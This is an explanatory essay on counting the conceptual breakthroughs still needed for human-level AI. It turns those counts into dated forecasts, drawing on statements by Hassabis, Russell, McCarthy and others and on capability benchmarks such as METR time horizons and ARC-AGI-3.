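# How many breakthroughs remain before human-level AI, and how a count becomes a date

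## What it means to count the remaining breakthroughs

Human-level artificial intelligence, which researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work people can do. Researchers disagree about how near it is. Many of them express the remaining distance as the number of breakthrough ideas still needed, from none to several.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and ran it, under Google's ownership, until 2026, has given a well-known recent count. At Davos in January 2026 he said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs" before AGI, which he put five to ten years away (Alex Kantrowitz, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). In April he told the start-up investor Y Combinator that there was about an even chance that any big idea was still missing, that he did not think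 more than one or two were, and that he expected AGI around 2030 (StationLM, *How to Build the Future*, 2026). By October, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he expected AGI within two to three years.

From January to April, Hassabis kept two as the upper limit of his count, but his date moved earlier. This may be partly because he raised the odds that no breakthroughs are needed. In January he leaned towards needing new ideas, and by April he called it even. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) linked his May forecast, still about 2030 with 2029 as a possibility, to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared the January forecast with a later one of "2030 plus or minus a year" and sided with the slower forecast.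 He expects no AGI this decade. Neither man's date follows from the phrase "one or two". A forecaster needs several other quantities to turn the phrase into a date, and most people who quote it leave them out.

### The terms

For the purpose of counting, a breakthrough is a new idea or method that gives AI an ability that more of the same computing and data would not have given it. This definition excludes a lot of clever work. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen tenfold every two years. Many ideas contributed to that fall, but a developer with ten times as many chips could have reached the same performance without them.

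Scaling, the alternative to a breakthrough, means adding computing power, data and training to known methods. It was the biggest driver of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released in 2019 and 2023. In practice, the line between scaling and invention is blurry. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation", and two careful people could disagree about whether a given training trick counts as scaling or invention.

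A paradigm is a family of methods that share one basic design, and paradigms nest inside one another. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, in Astral Codex Ten, pictures them as an evolutionary tree in which today's chatbots share a recent ancestor with one another and a very distant one with other kinds of neural network. Someone who thinks AGI needs a "new paradigm" might mean replacing large language models while keeping everything they are built on, or might mean a break much nearer the root of the tree. Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm is needed, and that question has to come before how long it will take.

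Four past advances serve as yardsticks in nearly every argument about the count.

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are layers of adjustable numerical connections, by comparing their output with reference data and changing the connections to reduce the error. Its basic ideas go back to the 1970s and 1980s, but it became the dominant approach in AI from about 2010, when researchers had enough data and computing power.

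The transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, lets every word of a text draw directly on every other word. Large language models use this design and learn by predicting pieces of text from the internet.

In training on human feedback, people judge which of a model's answers are most useful, and developers then adjust the model to give more answers like those. In 2022, this method turned erratic text predictors into chatbots the public could use.

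In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcing the chains that end in a correct, checkable result. OpenAI's o1 model made the method prominent in 2024, when it scored 70% on a test of doctoral-level science questions. GPT-4 had scored little better than chance on the same test.

The last of these shows how hard it can be to separate ideas from scale. 80,000 Hours reports that training models to reason in this way did not seem to work before 2023, because single steps were so unreliable that chains of reasoning soon went wrong. If a model never gets near the right answer, training has nothing to reinforce. Stronger models made the idea usable. A historian could credit the gain in reasoning to the idea or to the earlier scaling, and the count of breakthroughs depends on which.

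### Why anyone counts ideas

Most quantitative forecasts of AI rest on trends in computing power, which are easy to measure. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computing power used for training grows more than fourfold a year. Better algorithms make each unit go about three times further each year, so "effective" computing power grows about twelvefold a year. On that trend, developers could by about 2028 train a model with 300,000 times the effective computing power of GPT-4, the same multiple that separated GPT-4 from GPT-2. A forecaster can then ask what a second increase of that size would bring and use the trend to estimate when it would happen.

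The method is attractive because it requires no opinion about undiscovered ideas, but its weakness is the assumption that every ability AGI requires will improve with more of what developers already do. The most commonly suggested exception is continual learning, or lasting learning from new experience after training ends. Current models do not change when they look something up or finish a job. 80,000 Hours lists among the objections to its own case that AI may be unable to learn most jobs without continual learning and much more efficient learning, and that neither will come without a bigger breakthrough. It adds that more training and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can hold in view at once) might be enough anyway. The breakthrough count is the number of new ideas needed if they are not.

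Tim Genewein's Google DeepMind essay *What comes after AGI?* (2026) treats scaling and new technological paradigms as separate routes from AGI to something beyond it. But the gaps it describes in present systems are familiar ones, including continual learning, models of the surrounding world and the ability to form new concepts. The Russian-language summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026) reports that scientists do not agree on whether existing designs can close those gaps.

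Past trends in AI already include the effects of past breakthroughs. When gains from larger training runs seemed to be fading in 2024, for example, reasoning models arrived and the trends held or steepened. Extrapolating such a trend assumes that new ideas will keep arriving at the old pace, so a forecaster who also adds a delay for each missing breakthrough may be counting the same difficulty twice. The forecaster could also underestimate the difficulty if the missing idea is much larger than the ones that sustained the trend.

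80,000 Hours expects growth in chips, money and research staff to hit bottlenecks around 2030. If scaling has not produced AGI by then, progress would depend much more on ideas, so the number of remaining breakthroughs would matter more.

### What turns a count into a date

**Unit size** is how large an advance must be to count as one breakthrough. Hassabis told Axios in December 2025, according to RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*, that he meant advances on the level of the transformer or AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top-ranked Go player in 2016. Most people who repeat his "one or two" leave out that qualification.

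Counting missing abilities is different from counting breakthroughs, because a single idea might supply several abilities and scaling might supply others. In January Hassabis named as missing continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Those four or five items are compatible with a count of one or two breakthroughs. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* describes a very similar list as "several major advances." A forum post, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, points out that he sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably. If so, the list is one entry shorter.

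The **arrival rate** is how many breakthroughs of a given size come per year, and its inverse is the average gap between them. 80,000 Hours estimates that new drivers of progress, such as reasoning models, have recently appeared every one or two years, and that more fundamental advances, such as the transformer or deep learning, have appeared every ten years or so. At those rates, two advances of the smaller kind would take two to four years if they came one after the other, and two of the larger kind would take about twenty. A claim that "two breakthroughs" remain can therefore support a date before 2030 or one in the 2040s, depending on the size of breakthrough meant, which the speaker may never have specified.

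These calculations are crude. Researchers work on several problems at once, and there are far more of them than in 2017. A past rate also covers advances of every sort, whereas AGI would need the particular ones that are missing. An invention as important as the transformer could arrive next year without helping to solve continual learning. A missing idea may also already exist. Deep learning existed for decades before there was enough data and computing power for it to work well, and Alexander suspects that if scaling stalls, laboratories will find the next paradigm among existing proposals.

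After a discovery, someone still has to build a system that uses the idea at full size. This took five years for the transformer, which led to ChatGPT. Chain-of-thought reasoning moved much faster, and OpenAI announced o3, a far stronger successor to o1, three months after o1. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that the next lag will be short even for a large idea, because most of the transformer's five years went into scaling up and the big laboratories now have the computing power. That seems right for a method that runs well on existing chips and learns from existing data. A method that had to learn from long experience in the physical world might have much less of the infrastructure it needs, and nobody can say in advance which kind the missing idea will be.

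The number of breakthroughs remaining depends on how human-level AI is defined. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested that the world has more or less "whooshed by" AGI already. Hassabis flatly rejected this when Kantrowitz put it to him. He requires a system to have all the cognitive capabilities humans have, including the ability to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and a new genre of art. He also requires the physical skill of an athlete. 80,000 Hours requires a system to do almost all cognitive tasks, rather than all of them, but to do them better than humans.

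Without contradicting themselves, a forecaster could answer "none" for a system that does most remote office work and "two" for a system that meets Hassabis's bar. The choice of bar also determines what counts as evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its best internal model had solved over 100 open mathematical problems. Under many definitions that is major progress towards AGI. Hassabis had said in January that solving any number of such problems would not be enough for him, because he wants a system that can come up with the important conjectures itself.

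These quantities depend on one another. If only larger advances count as breakthroughs, they happen less often and the lag is probably longer. A more distant endpoint tends to raise the count. Two people who agree that two breakthroughs remain can therefore still disagree about the unit, endpoint, rate and lag that determine the date.

### Dates as probabilities

Nobody knows any of these quantities exactly, so a forecast should spread its confidence over many years. A probability distribution does this by assigning a chance to each possible date, with the chances adding up to 100%. An invented example of ten equally likely futures, split evenly as Hassabis split his odds in April, shows how to read one.

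| If AGI turns out to need | AGI arrives in |
|---|---|
| no further breakthrough | 2028, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2035 |
| one or two breakthroughs | 2031, 2034, 2038, 2045, 2060 |

AGI arrives by the end of 2030 in three of the ten futures, so the forecaster gives it a 30% chance of arriving by then, and 2030 is the 30th percentile. It arrives by the end of 2032 in five of them, so 2032 is the median, the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. The 90th percentile is 2045. The average of the ten dates is 2036, four years after the median, because one very late date raises it. Forecasters mostly quote medians for this reason.

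In the example, one future that needs a breakthrough reaches AGI in 2031, before two of the futures that need none. A required breakthrough makes an early date less likely without ruling it out. Similarly, Alexander's central estimate on Astral Codex Ten is that the next advance as big as the large language model will take nine years, but he gives a 25% chance that it comes within three. He treats nine years as close to an upper bound because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly.

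A phrase such as "2030 plus or minus a year" conveys much less than this. Without percentages, a listener cannot tell whether 2031 is the speaker's 60th or 95th percentile, and the difference is large for anyone who has to plan around the date.

### Three broad positions

Some people think AGI needs no further breakthroughs. They expect present methods to reach it with more computing power and ordinary improvements, so the date depends on money, chips, data and engineering. This view allows for many new inventions, as long as each is no bigger than those already included in existing trends. 80,000 Hours bases its case mainly on extrapolating such trends, but still expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030.

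Others think that one or a few breakthroughs remain. Hassabis held this view in January, before he moved to even odds. People in this group can usually name what is missing, and many expect large language models to be part of the finished system. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the only debate in his mind was whether such models are "a key component or the only component".

The remaining position is that many breakthroughs are needed, or that nobody knows how many. If the number is large and known, a forecaster can still calculate a date from rates and lags, and it will be late. If the number is unknown, perhaps because present systems are weak in ways that researchers do not yet understand well, the forecaster first has to assign probabilities to different counts, and the resulting dates will depend heavily on how much probability goes to the high ones.

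## Stuart Russell's list and other inventories of missing abilities

People who count the missing breakthroughs usually start from a list of things AI cannot yet do. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, published such a list in *Human Compatible* (2019), three years before ChatGPT. He described four problems that researchers would have to solve to reach human-level AI: understanding language with common sense, learning concepts and theories cumulatively, discovering new actions, and managing one's own mental activity. After those, he wrote, "there may be more, but not very many more."

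Russell arrived at his list by imagining that somebody gathered the leading AI experts, gave them unlimited resources and asked them to combine the best existing ideas into one human-level system. He expected that system to break in the real world, because it would not understand what was going on or foresee the consequences of its actions. He thought researchers could work out what was missing by studying how it would break. He argued that more engineers, data and computing power would not help, since faster machines "just give you the wrong answer more quickly."

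In the seven years since Stuart Russell made his list, AI has advanced on all four problems, though at different speeds and for different reasons.

### Language and common sense

People pass on most of what they know through language, so a machine that understood what it read would quickly acquire thousands of years of learning. In 2019 machines could extract simple facts from clear sentences but could not answer questions that needed long chains of reasoning across several sources. Russell's example was a school science question for nine-year-olds about the best surface for a roller-skate race (gravel, sand, blacktop or grass). To answer it, a machine has to parse the sentences and know that people wear the skates and that the "surface" is what they skate on, not where the spectators sit.

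Russell saw a chicken-and-egg problem in machine reading, because reading requires knowledge and most knowledge comes from reading. In principle a system could read easy texts, learn from them and move on to harder ones, but in practice its early mistakes caused more mistakes. Carnegie Mellon University's Never-Ending Language Learning project, NELL, collected over 120 million beliefs from the web between 2010 and 2018, and had confidence in 3% of them. One was that Nepal was also known as the United States. Human experts had to keep removing nonsensical beliefs.

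Russell suspected that no single breakthrough would reverse this spiral. He proposed a mixture of hand-entered knowledge, richer ways of representing facts and better handling of uncertainty. So by his own account, one of his four "conceptual breakthroughs" may not be a breakthrough.

Machines passed tests like the roller-skate question almost immediately. Russell had mentioned the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo project, which worked on school science exams, as one of the serious efforts. Peter Clark and colleagues reported in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) that Aristo had scored more than 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in an eighth-grade exam, compared with 59.3% for the best system of 2016. Most of the improvement came from new language models.

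Russell had set a harder test in an interview in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*. He wanted a machine to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, not multiple choice, showing the derivations that led to its answers. Models have since done something close to this in mathematics. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think wrote proofs in ordinary language, and the contest's own graders gave it 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal score. The open problems that OpenAI said its internal model had solved in September 2026 are harder still.

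The progress came mainly from scaling an existing idea. The transformer was two years old when Russell's book came out, and developers then made it larger, trained it on more text and added training on human feedback. Nobody had to solve the bootstrapping problem in the form he described. He had told Ford that the missing breakthroughs "have nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines," and for language this was largely wrong.

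In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) still described language systems' understanding as "brittle and often parrot-like," even though they processed thousands of times more text in a few days than any person ever reads. He thought it likely that within a decade the field would swing back from end-to-end deep learning, in which one network learns the whole task from data, towards systems built from separate parts with clear meanings in logic and probability. So far, the leading language models have gone the other way. But they now write and run programs, search databases and submit proofs to checking software, so some of the logic Russell wanted has returned as tools. His forecast about timing was more accurate. In February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that AI would figure out language in the 2020s, though not perfectly.

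He also suggested asking a machine to read every document available at the end of 1973 and assess the likely outcome of the impeachment process against President Nixon. A current chatbot can write a good assessment, but the test is now difficult to use because the chatbot's training data includes text written after Nixon resigned the following August. The remaining language problem is mostly reliability. Models still produce fluent false statements, and a person without the relevant knowledge may not notice.

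### Learning that builds on itself

In September 2015 the LIGO detectors in Washington and Louisiana registered gravitational waves from two merging black holes. Physicists knew what to look for because they had used Einstein's theory to predict the exact shape of the signal. Russell took this as evidence that learning from data alone could not be enough. He thought no learner could take everything people have ever seen and heard and jump straight to the right explanation of the LIGO signal. People reached that explanation because each generation wrote down its concepts, and the next used them to make better ones.

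He identified two things that machines could not do. One was deciding which facts matter to a new problem. A model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge should include the day of the week and the baseball schedule, and a model of gravitational waves should ignore both. Engineers made these choices for their programs, using their own knowledge of the world.

Machines also had to invent useful concepts. Russell described a robot that learns backgammon by watching people play. It notices that players sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two, and it can state the rules more concisely if it invents the concept of "doubles". Researchers already had programs that could do this in simple cases. In complicated cases the number of possible concepts becomes enormous, and he thought searching among them needed a new idea. He was intrigued that deep networks trained on images often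 found useful intermediate features, such as eyes and stripes, with very simple learning methods. If researchers understood how this worked, he wrote, they might apply the same approach to scientific concepts.

He also complained about how much data machines needed. He told the Carnegie Council that a child learns what a giraffe is from one picture in a picture book and doesn't need two million.

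Scaling has dealt with much of the giraffe problem. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but about a hundred times as many adjustable connections. Given one definition of an invented word, GPT-3 could use the word correctly in a sentence because it had already learned a great deal about words, animals and sentences. This is close to what Russell meant by using old knowledge to learn new things quickly.

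But GPT-3 kept nothing from the exchange, and its successors still lack continual learning. Knowledge accumulates mostly outside the model, when a laboratory trains a new version on newer text.

The evidence on whether AI can invent concepts is mixed. A model that proves an open theorem may well have had to devise new intermediate ideas, and OpenAI's results are hard to explain as recall. Choosing worthwhile questions and judging the answers seem to be separate skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, so it cannot settle much.

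### Discovering actions

Russell considered the ability to plan at several levels of detail the most important step towards human-level AI. He estimated that writing a doctoral thesis takes about a trillion individual muscle commands, and nobody plans them one at a time. People think in large units such as "apply for a visa", then break each into smaller ones when the time comes. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he said that AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, whereas driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions.

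By 2019, researchers had algorithms that could plan with large units of action if a person supplied the units and explained how to break them down, but they had no good method for creating the units. Russell's example was a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. Engineers can train it to stand up by rewarding it for raising its head, but then they have supplied the idea of standing. He wanted the robot to discover for itself that standing is useful because it makes walking, shaking hands and seeing over walls possible.

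Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues had already done some work in this direction. In *Diversity is All You Need* (2018), they gave simulated robots no task and rewarded them only for behaving in ways that an observer program could tell apart. Some learned to walk and jump without anyone describing those behaviours to them, though that is much less than understanding what walking is for.

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI can do on its own, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to a fifth. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026)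 gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and says that METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer times. The tasks are mostly software work with results that a program can check.

Several things contributed to this, including larger models, training in chain-of-thought reasoning and better software for running models as agents, and METR's figures do not separate their effects. Language probably helped more than Russell expected. He had pointed out that people inherit their library of actions through language and culture, and a model trained on text acquires it that way too. Its training data include thousands of descriptions of how to repair a program or organise a conference, so it can break such a job into sensible parts without having discovered them itself.

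If that is right, machines can now make long plans without having solved the problem Russell posed. The difference matters most for tasks whose steps no one has written down, such as many physical skills. Russell wrote that a solution could come at any moment, "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way." Whether such a combination would count as a breakthrough depends on how large an advance must be to count as one.

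### Managing one's own thinking

A Go player choosing a move has to decide what to think about and for how long. AlphaGo did this well because all its thinking was of one kind. Each step added a branch to a tree of possible moves and evaluated the resulting position, and the program chose the branches that seemed most likely to improve its decision. It took millions or billions of steps per move. Russell guessed that Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, needed only a few thousand because he could think in more varied ways. He could divide the board into smaller contests, set a goal such as keeping one group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves because they ignored a threat.

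Researchers had no method for organising such a mixture. Russell thought that AlphaGo's simple arrangement could not work in the real world, where a system faces billions of steps and almost unlimited choices.

The biggest advance here did come from an idea, chain-of-thought training, which also teaches models to manage the chain. The Chinese company DeepSeek documented the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), after training an existing language model by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. As training went on, its answers grew longer and it began to re-examine its own steps. The network stayed the same size throughout, so the gain came from the training method, which earlier scaling had made workable.

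That covers a good part of what Russell asked for, since a reasoning model can set subgoals, drop an approach and try a different kind of argument. Models are weaker at deciding what to keep in mind over a long task. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts systems into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The best model scored below 1% when the test appeared in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% in September in its standard set-up, and that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for managing its context. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to have been keeping track of the right information, which engineers could relieve with software around the model.

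### Later inventories

Russell wrote his list of four alone, whereas Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts for *Deep Limitations?* (2021) and collected 40 limitations of deep learning. Her list being ten times as long doesn't mean her experts thought AGI was ten times as far away, because a limitation can be narrow and several can describe the same weakness in different ways.

Cremer was more interested in why the experts disagreed. She traced their disagreements to five open scientific questions about abstraction, generalisation, explanatory models, the emergence of planning, and intervention. For instance, an optimist could expect planning to emerge in larger networks as a by-product of training, while a pessimist thought someone would have to design it in. Both could list planning as a missing ability and still disagree about whether it required a breakthrough. Events since 2021 have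 favoured the optimists on planning, at least for tasks that people have described in text.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their inventory consists of ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of data on human mental tests. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred.

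| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

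A score of 57 does not mean that 57% of the work is done, because the equal weights are a convention and the last points may be much harder to gain than the first. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models would surely score higher on reasoning. The zero for storing long-term memories is more informative than the total, because developers gained points on seven other abilities between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but none on this one.

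Hendrycks and colleagues also describe how developers work around such gaps. A very long context window lets a model behave as if it remembered last week's work, although it is only rereading the record of it. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that people can mistake them for the missing abilities.

In a companion essay, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja and Laura Hiscott also asked what it would take to close each gap. They expected ordinary research and engineering to close most of them, including the gaps in vision and hearing, and thought continual learning was the main one that would need a breakthrough. This makes their essay more useful than a bare list for counting breakthroughs, though it depends on their judgement of which research trends will hold.

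In January 2025 Hassabis named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing abilities, and complained that models were very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. A year later he had added continual learning and was asking for better reasoning and planning over long periods. That narrower complaint makes sense, because reasoning models had improved a great deal in between. Hierarchical planning is nearly the same as the problem that Russell thought most important.

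Consistency is an odd entry because it is a property of all the abilities together. A developer might achieve it by fixing weaknesses one at a time, which is ordinary engineering and could go on for years. Or the weaknesses might share a cause, such as a failure to generalise properly from training, in which case a single idea could remove many of them. A forecaster cannot tell which is true from Hassabis's complaint alone.

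### From a list to a count

These inventories overlap on memory and planning, but they range from three or four entries to forty. Russell's list changed with the occasion. He named two missing pieces to Ford, four in the book, and three in 2022, when he left out the management of thinking. He never said that the shorter versions were complete, and a forecaster who took the number of entries as the number of breakthroughs would have got a different answer each time.

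His four problems also show that the number of missing abilities can differ from the number of new ideas needed. Most of the progress on language came from scaling up an idea that was already two years old in 2019. One new idea, training on chains of reasoning, brought large gains in both long tasks and the management of thinking. Lasting, cumulative learning is still an open problem. Someone who read the list in 2019 as four breakthroughs to be made one after another would have been too pessimistic about three of the problems, but might still be right about cumulative learning.

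Nobody knows how many breakthroughs it will take to solve the version of the fourth problem that Hassabis calls continual learning.

It may take no breakthroughs, as 80,000 Hours allowed, if longer context windows, more frequent training and notes that a model can look up are enough. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much managing context can achieve. An assistant that handles one company's accounts might need nothing more, as long as its notes are good and it consults them at the right moment. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a contortion, though an employer might not mind.

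Continual learning may take one breakthrough, and that breakthrough may close other gaps too. Suppose someone finds a way for a model to adjust its own connections safely as it works. The model would then have long-term memory, and it would need less room in its context window because it would no longer have to reread everything. It would probably also do better on projects that last for months, since it could learn from the first week's mistakes. Four entries on Hassabis's list would shrink or disappear together.

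Cremer and Jess Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to look for such cases. They asked experts to diagram which milestones depend on which others. A milestone that many others depend on deserves attention because reaching it could set off rapid progress elsewhere. Such a diagram is a better basis for a count than a list is, but the experts still have to guess at dependencies between abilities that nobody has built.

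Continual learning may also take several breakthroughs. A network trained on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A system that avoided this would still need to identify which of its experiences are worth keeping, and to learn from three or four examples when nobody marks its answers, as a new employee often must. These look like different problems, so a laboratory could solve one and remain stuck on the others.

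Finally, a solution could expose a difficulty that is not on the list. NELL kept learning for eight years, so in a sense it had continual learning, but what it accumulated was mostly error. A modern system would start with far more knowledge and might catch its mistakes, but it might also learn a subtly wrong lesson from one customer and apply it to the next thousand. Researchers would then need a reliable way for it to find and unlearn false lessons, which is not a separate entry on Hassabis's list. They would discover how hard that is only after building the system.

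A forecaster who starts from this single entry can therefore defend a count of zero, one or three, and should leave some room for more. The choice depends on what the system is for and whether the parts of the problem share a solution. Counting each entry on a longer list as one breakthrough hides these choices.

In an interview for Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell said that perhaps half a dozen major conceptual breakthroughs were needed. He had listed four or five in his book and was leaving room for one or two that he had not thought of. He added that the number might be ten, but not a hundred or a thousand. He based the extra breakthroughs on his general sense of the field. He made no matching deduction for abilities on his list that scaling might supply, and language turned out to be one of them.

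## The counts researchers have given, from McCarthy to 2026

John McCarthy organised the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched artificial intelligence as a field, and he later founded Stanford University's AI laboratory. In 1972 he wrote notes, in a computer file dated 30 December, to persuade DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to keep paying for AI research. Discussing how far away human-level intelligence was, he wrote that "some major stroke of genius is required and possibly more than one."

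McCarthy thought nobody could say definitely how long human-level AI would take, because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. After the first stroke of genius, it might take only a few years to build programs with all the intellectual abilities of people, or the field might need many discoveries, one after another. So he would say only that it would take between five and five hundred years.

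McCarthy's range comes from his uncertainty about the count. Five years is plausible if one idea is missing, someone finds it soon and the engineering goes quickly. Five hundred years would allow for a long chain of discoveries, each depending on the one before. He did not say how likely he thought each case was, and any arrival between 1977 and 2472 would fit his forecast.

The notes are more believable because of their purpose. Someone asking for money has a reason to promise quick results, and McCarthy's laboratory had once done so. According to The New York Times' *John McCarthy, Pioneer in Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 84* (2011), the laboratory's original goal was to build a working artificial intelligence within a decade, and that decade was almost over by the end of 1972.

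Other researchers were also becoming more cautious. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied old AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 27% expected adult human-level machines within 20 years, 32% within 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The 50 years ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, so on most definitions of human-level AI more than half of those surveyed were too optimistic.

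### 1.7 Einsteins

McCarthy's best-known estimate is a joke. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence* prints a version in which he asks for 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and the funding of 0.3 Manhattan Projects. James Clerk Maxwell wrote the equations of electromagnetism, and Michael Faraday did many of the experiments behind them. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs.

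The page dates the remark to 1978 but gives no source. Muehlhauser looked for the original, and the earliest source he found was a 1977 article. The article quotes McCarthy as saying that AI needs "conceptual breakthroughs", and then, "What you want is 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project". McCarthy added that the Einsteins should come first and that he expected it to take five to 500 years. The quotation does not mention Maxwells or Faradays.

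| Where the remark appears | Ideas | Funded engineering | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's notes, 1972 | one or more strokes of genius | — | 5 to 500 years |
| Article, 1977 | 1.7 Einsteins | 0.3 Manhattan Projects | 5 to 500 years |
| Article, 1978 | — | — | 5 to 500 years, for household robots |
| Marvin Minsky quoting McCarthy, 1981 | — | — | 4 to 400 years |
| The New York Times, 2011 | 1.8 Einsteins | 0.1 Manhattan Projects | — |
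| Los Angeles Times' *John McCarthy dies at 84; the father of artificial intelligence* (2011) | — | — | 5 to 500 years |
| BBVA OpenMind, undated | 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays | 0.3 Manhattan Projects | — |

The short version is fairly certain to be McCarthy's, since a journalist printed it during his lifetime and his own notes from five years earlier contain the same idea and range. The long version is much less certain. The Los Angeles Times reports that people often asked McCarthy when the breakthrough would come, so he may have varied the joke and added the Maxwells and Faradays himself, but someone else may have added them.

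The joke separates ideas from funded engineering and puts the ideas first. The comparison fits the history. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* explains that the bomb-makers of 1942 could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. They spent their money mainly on technical problems such as separating uranium-235 and manufacturing plutonium, and within three years they had two kinds of working weapon. Martin and Halina thought a crash programme in AI would be a much riskier investment, because nobody understood the principles of intelligence.

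A 2019 estimate puts the Manhattan Project's cost at about $30 billion in modern money, which makes McCarthy's 0.3 of a Manhattan Project about $9 billion. No AI project was near that scale at the time. In 2025 Amazon alone spent about four times the Manhattan Project's full cost on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI, so AI no longer lacks the engineering budget McCarthy called for.

His ordering has held up less well. The transformer did come before the money spent on scaling it, but chain-of-thought training became workable only after scaling, so in that case the engineering came first.

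In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), McCarthy wrote that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that nobody could therefore predict when human-level intelligence would arrive. He thought the computers of thirty years earlier were already fast enough, if people knew how to program them.

### One idea or six

The physicist David Deutsch wrote in the magazine *Aeon* in 2012 that researchers might need only one more idea to reach AGI, but that it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever." The programmer John Carmack, who co-created the video game *Doom* and founded an AGI company in 2022, has suggested that perhaps half a dozen insights are missing, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope.

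Carmack's count is six times Deutsch's, but Carmack was much more optimistic. In 2023 he put the chance of at least early signs of AGI by 2030 at about 60%. Deutsch gave no date and thought the field had never made any progress on the real problem.

Stuart Russell's count is close to Carmack's, since he listed four breakthroughs and then settled on about half a dozen. In *Human Compatible* he gave a timeline of about eighty years, which he described as more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Six breakthroughs in eighty years is one every thirteen years, while Carmack's six insights between 2023 and 2030 would be one every fourteen months. Some of this more than tenfold difference in rate must come from the two men counting advances of different sizes.

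Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superhuman AI to be disastrous, said in an April 2023 TED talk that his "wild guess" was that AI would surpass humanity after zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers. Demis Hassabis gave the same range three years later, for breakthroughs of nearly the same size, although developers had made at least one large advance in between by training models on chains of reasoning. If that advance was as big as the transformer, Yudkowsky's guess would now allow at most one more. His guess was also for AI beyond human level, so his number for AGI should, if anything, be lower.

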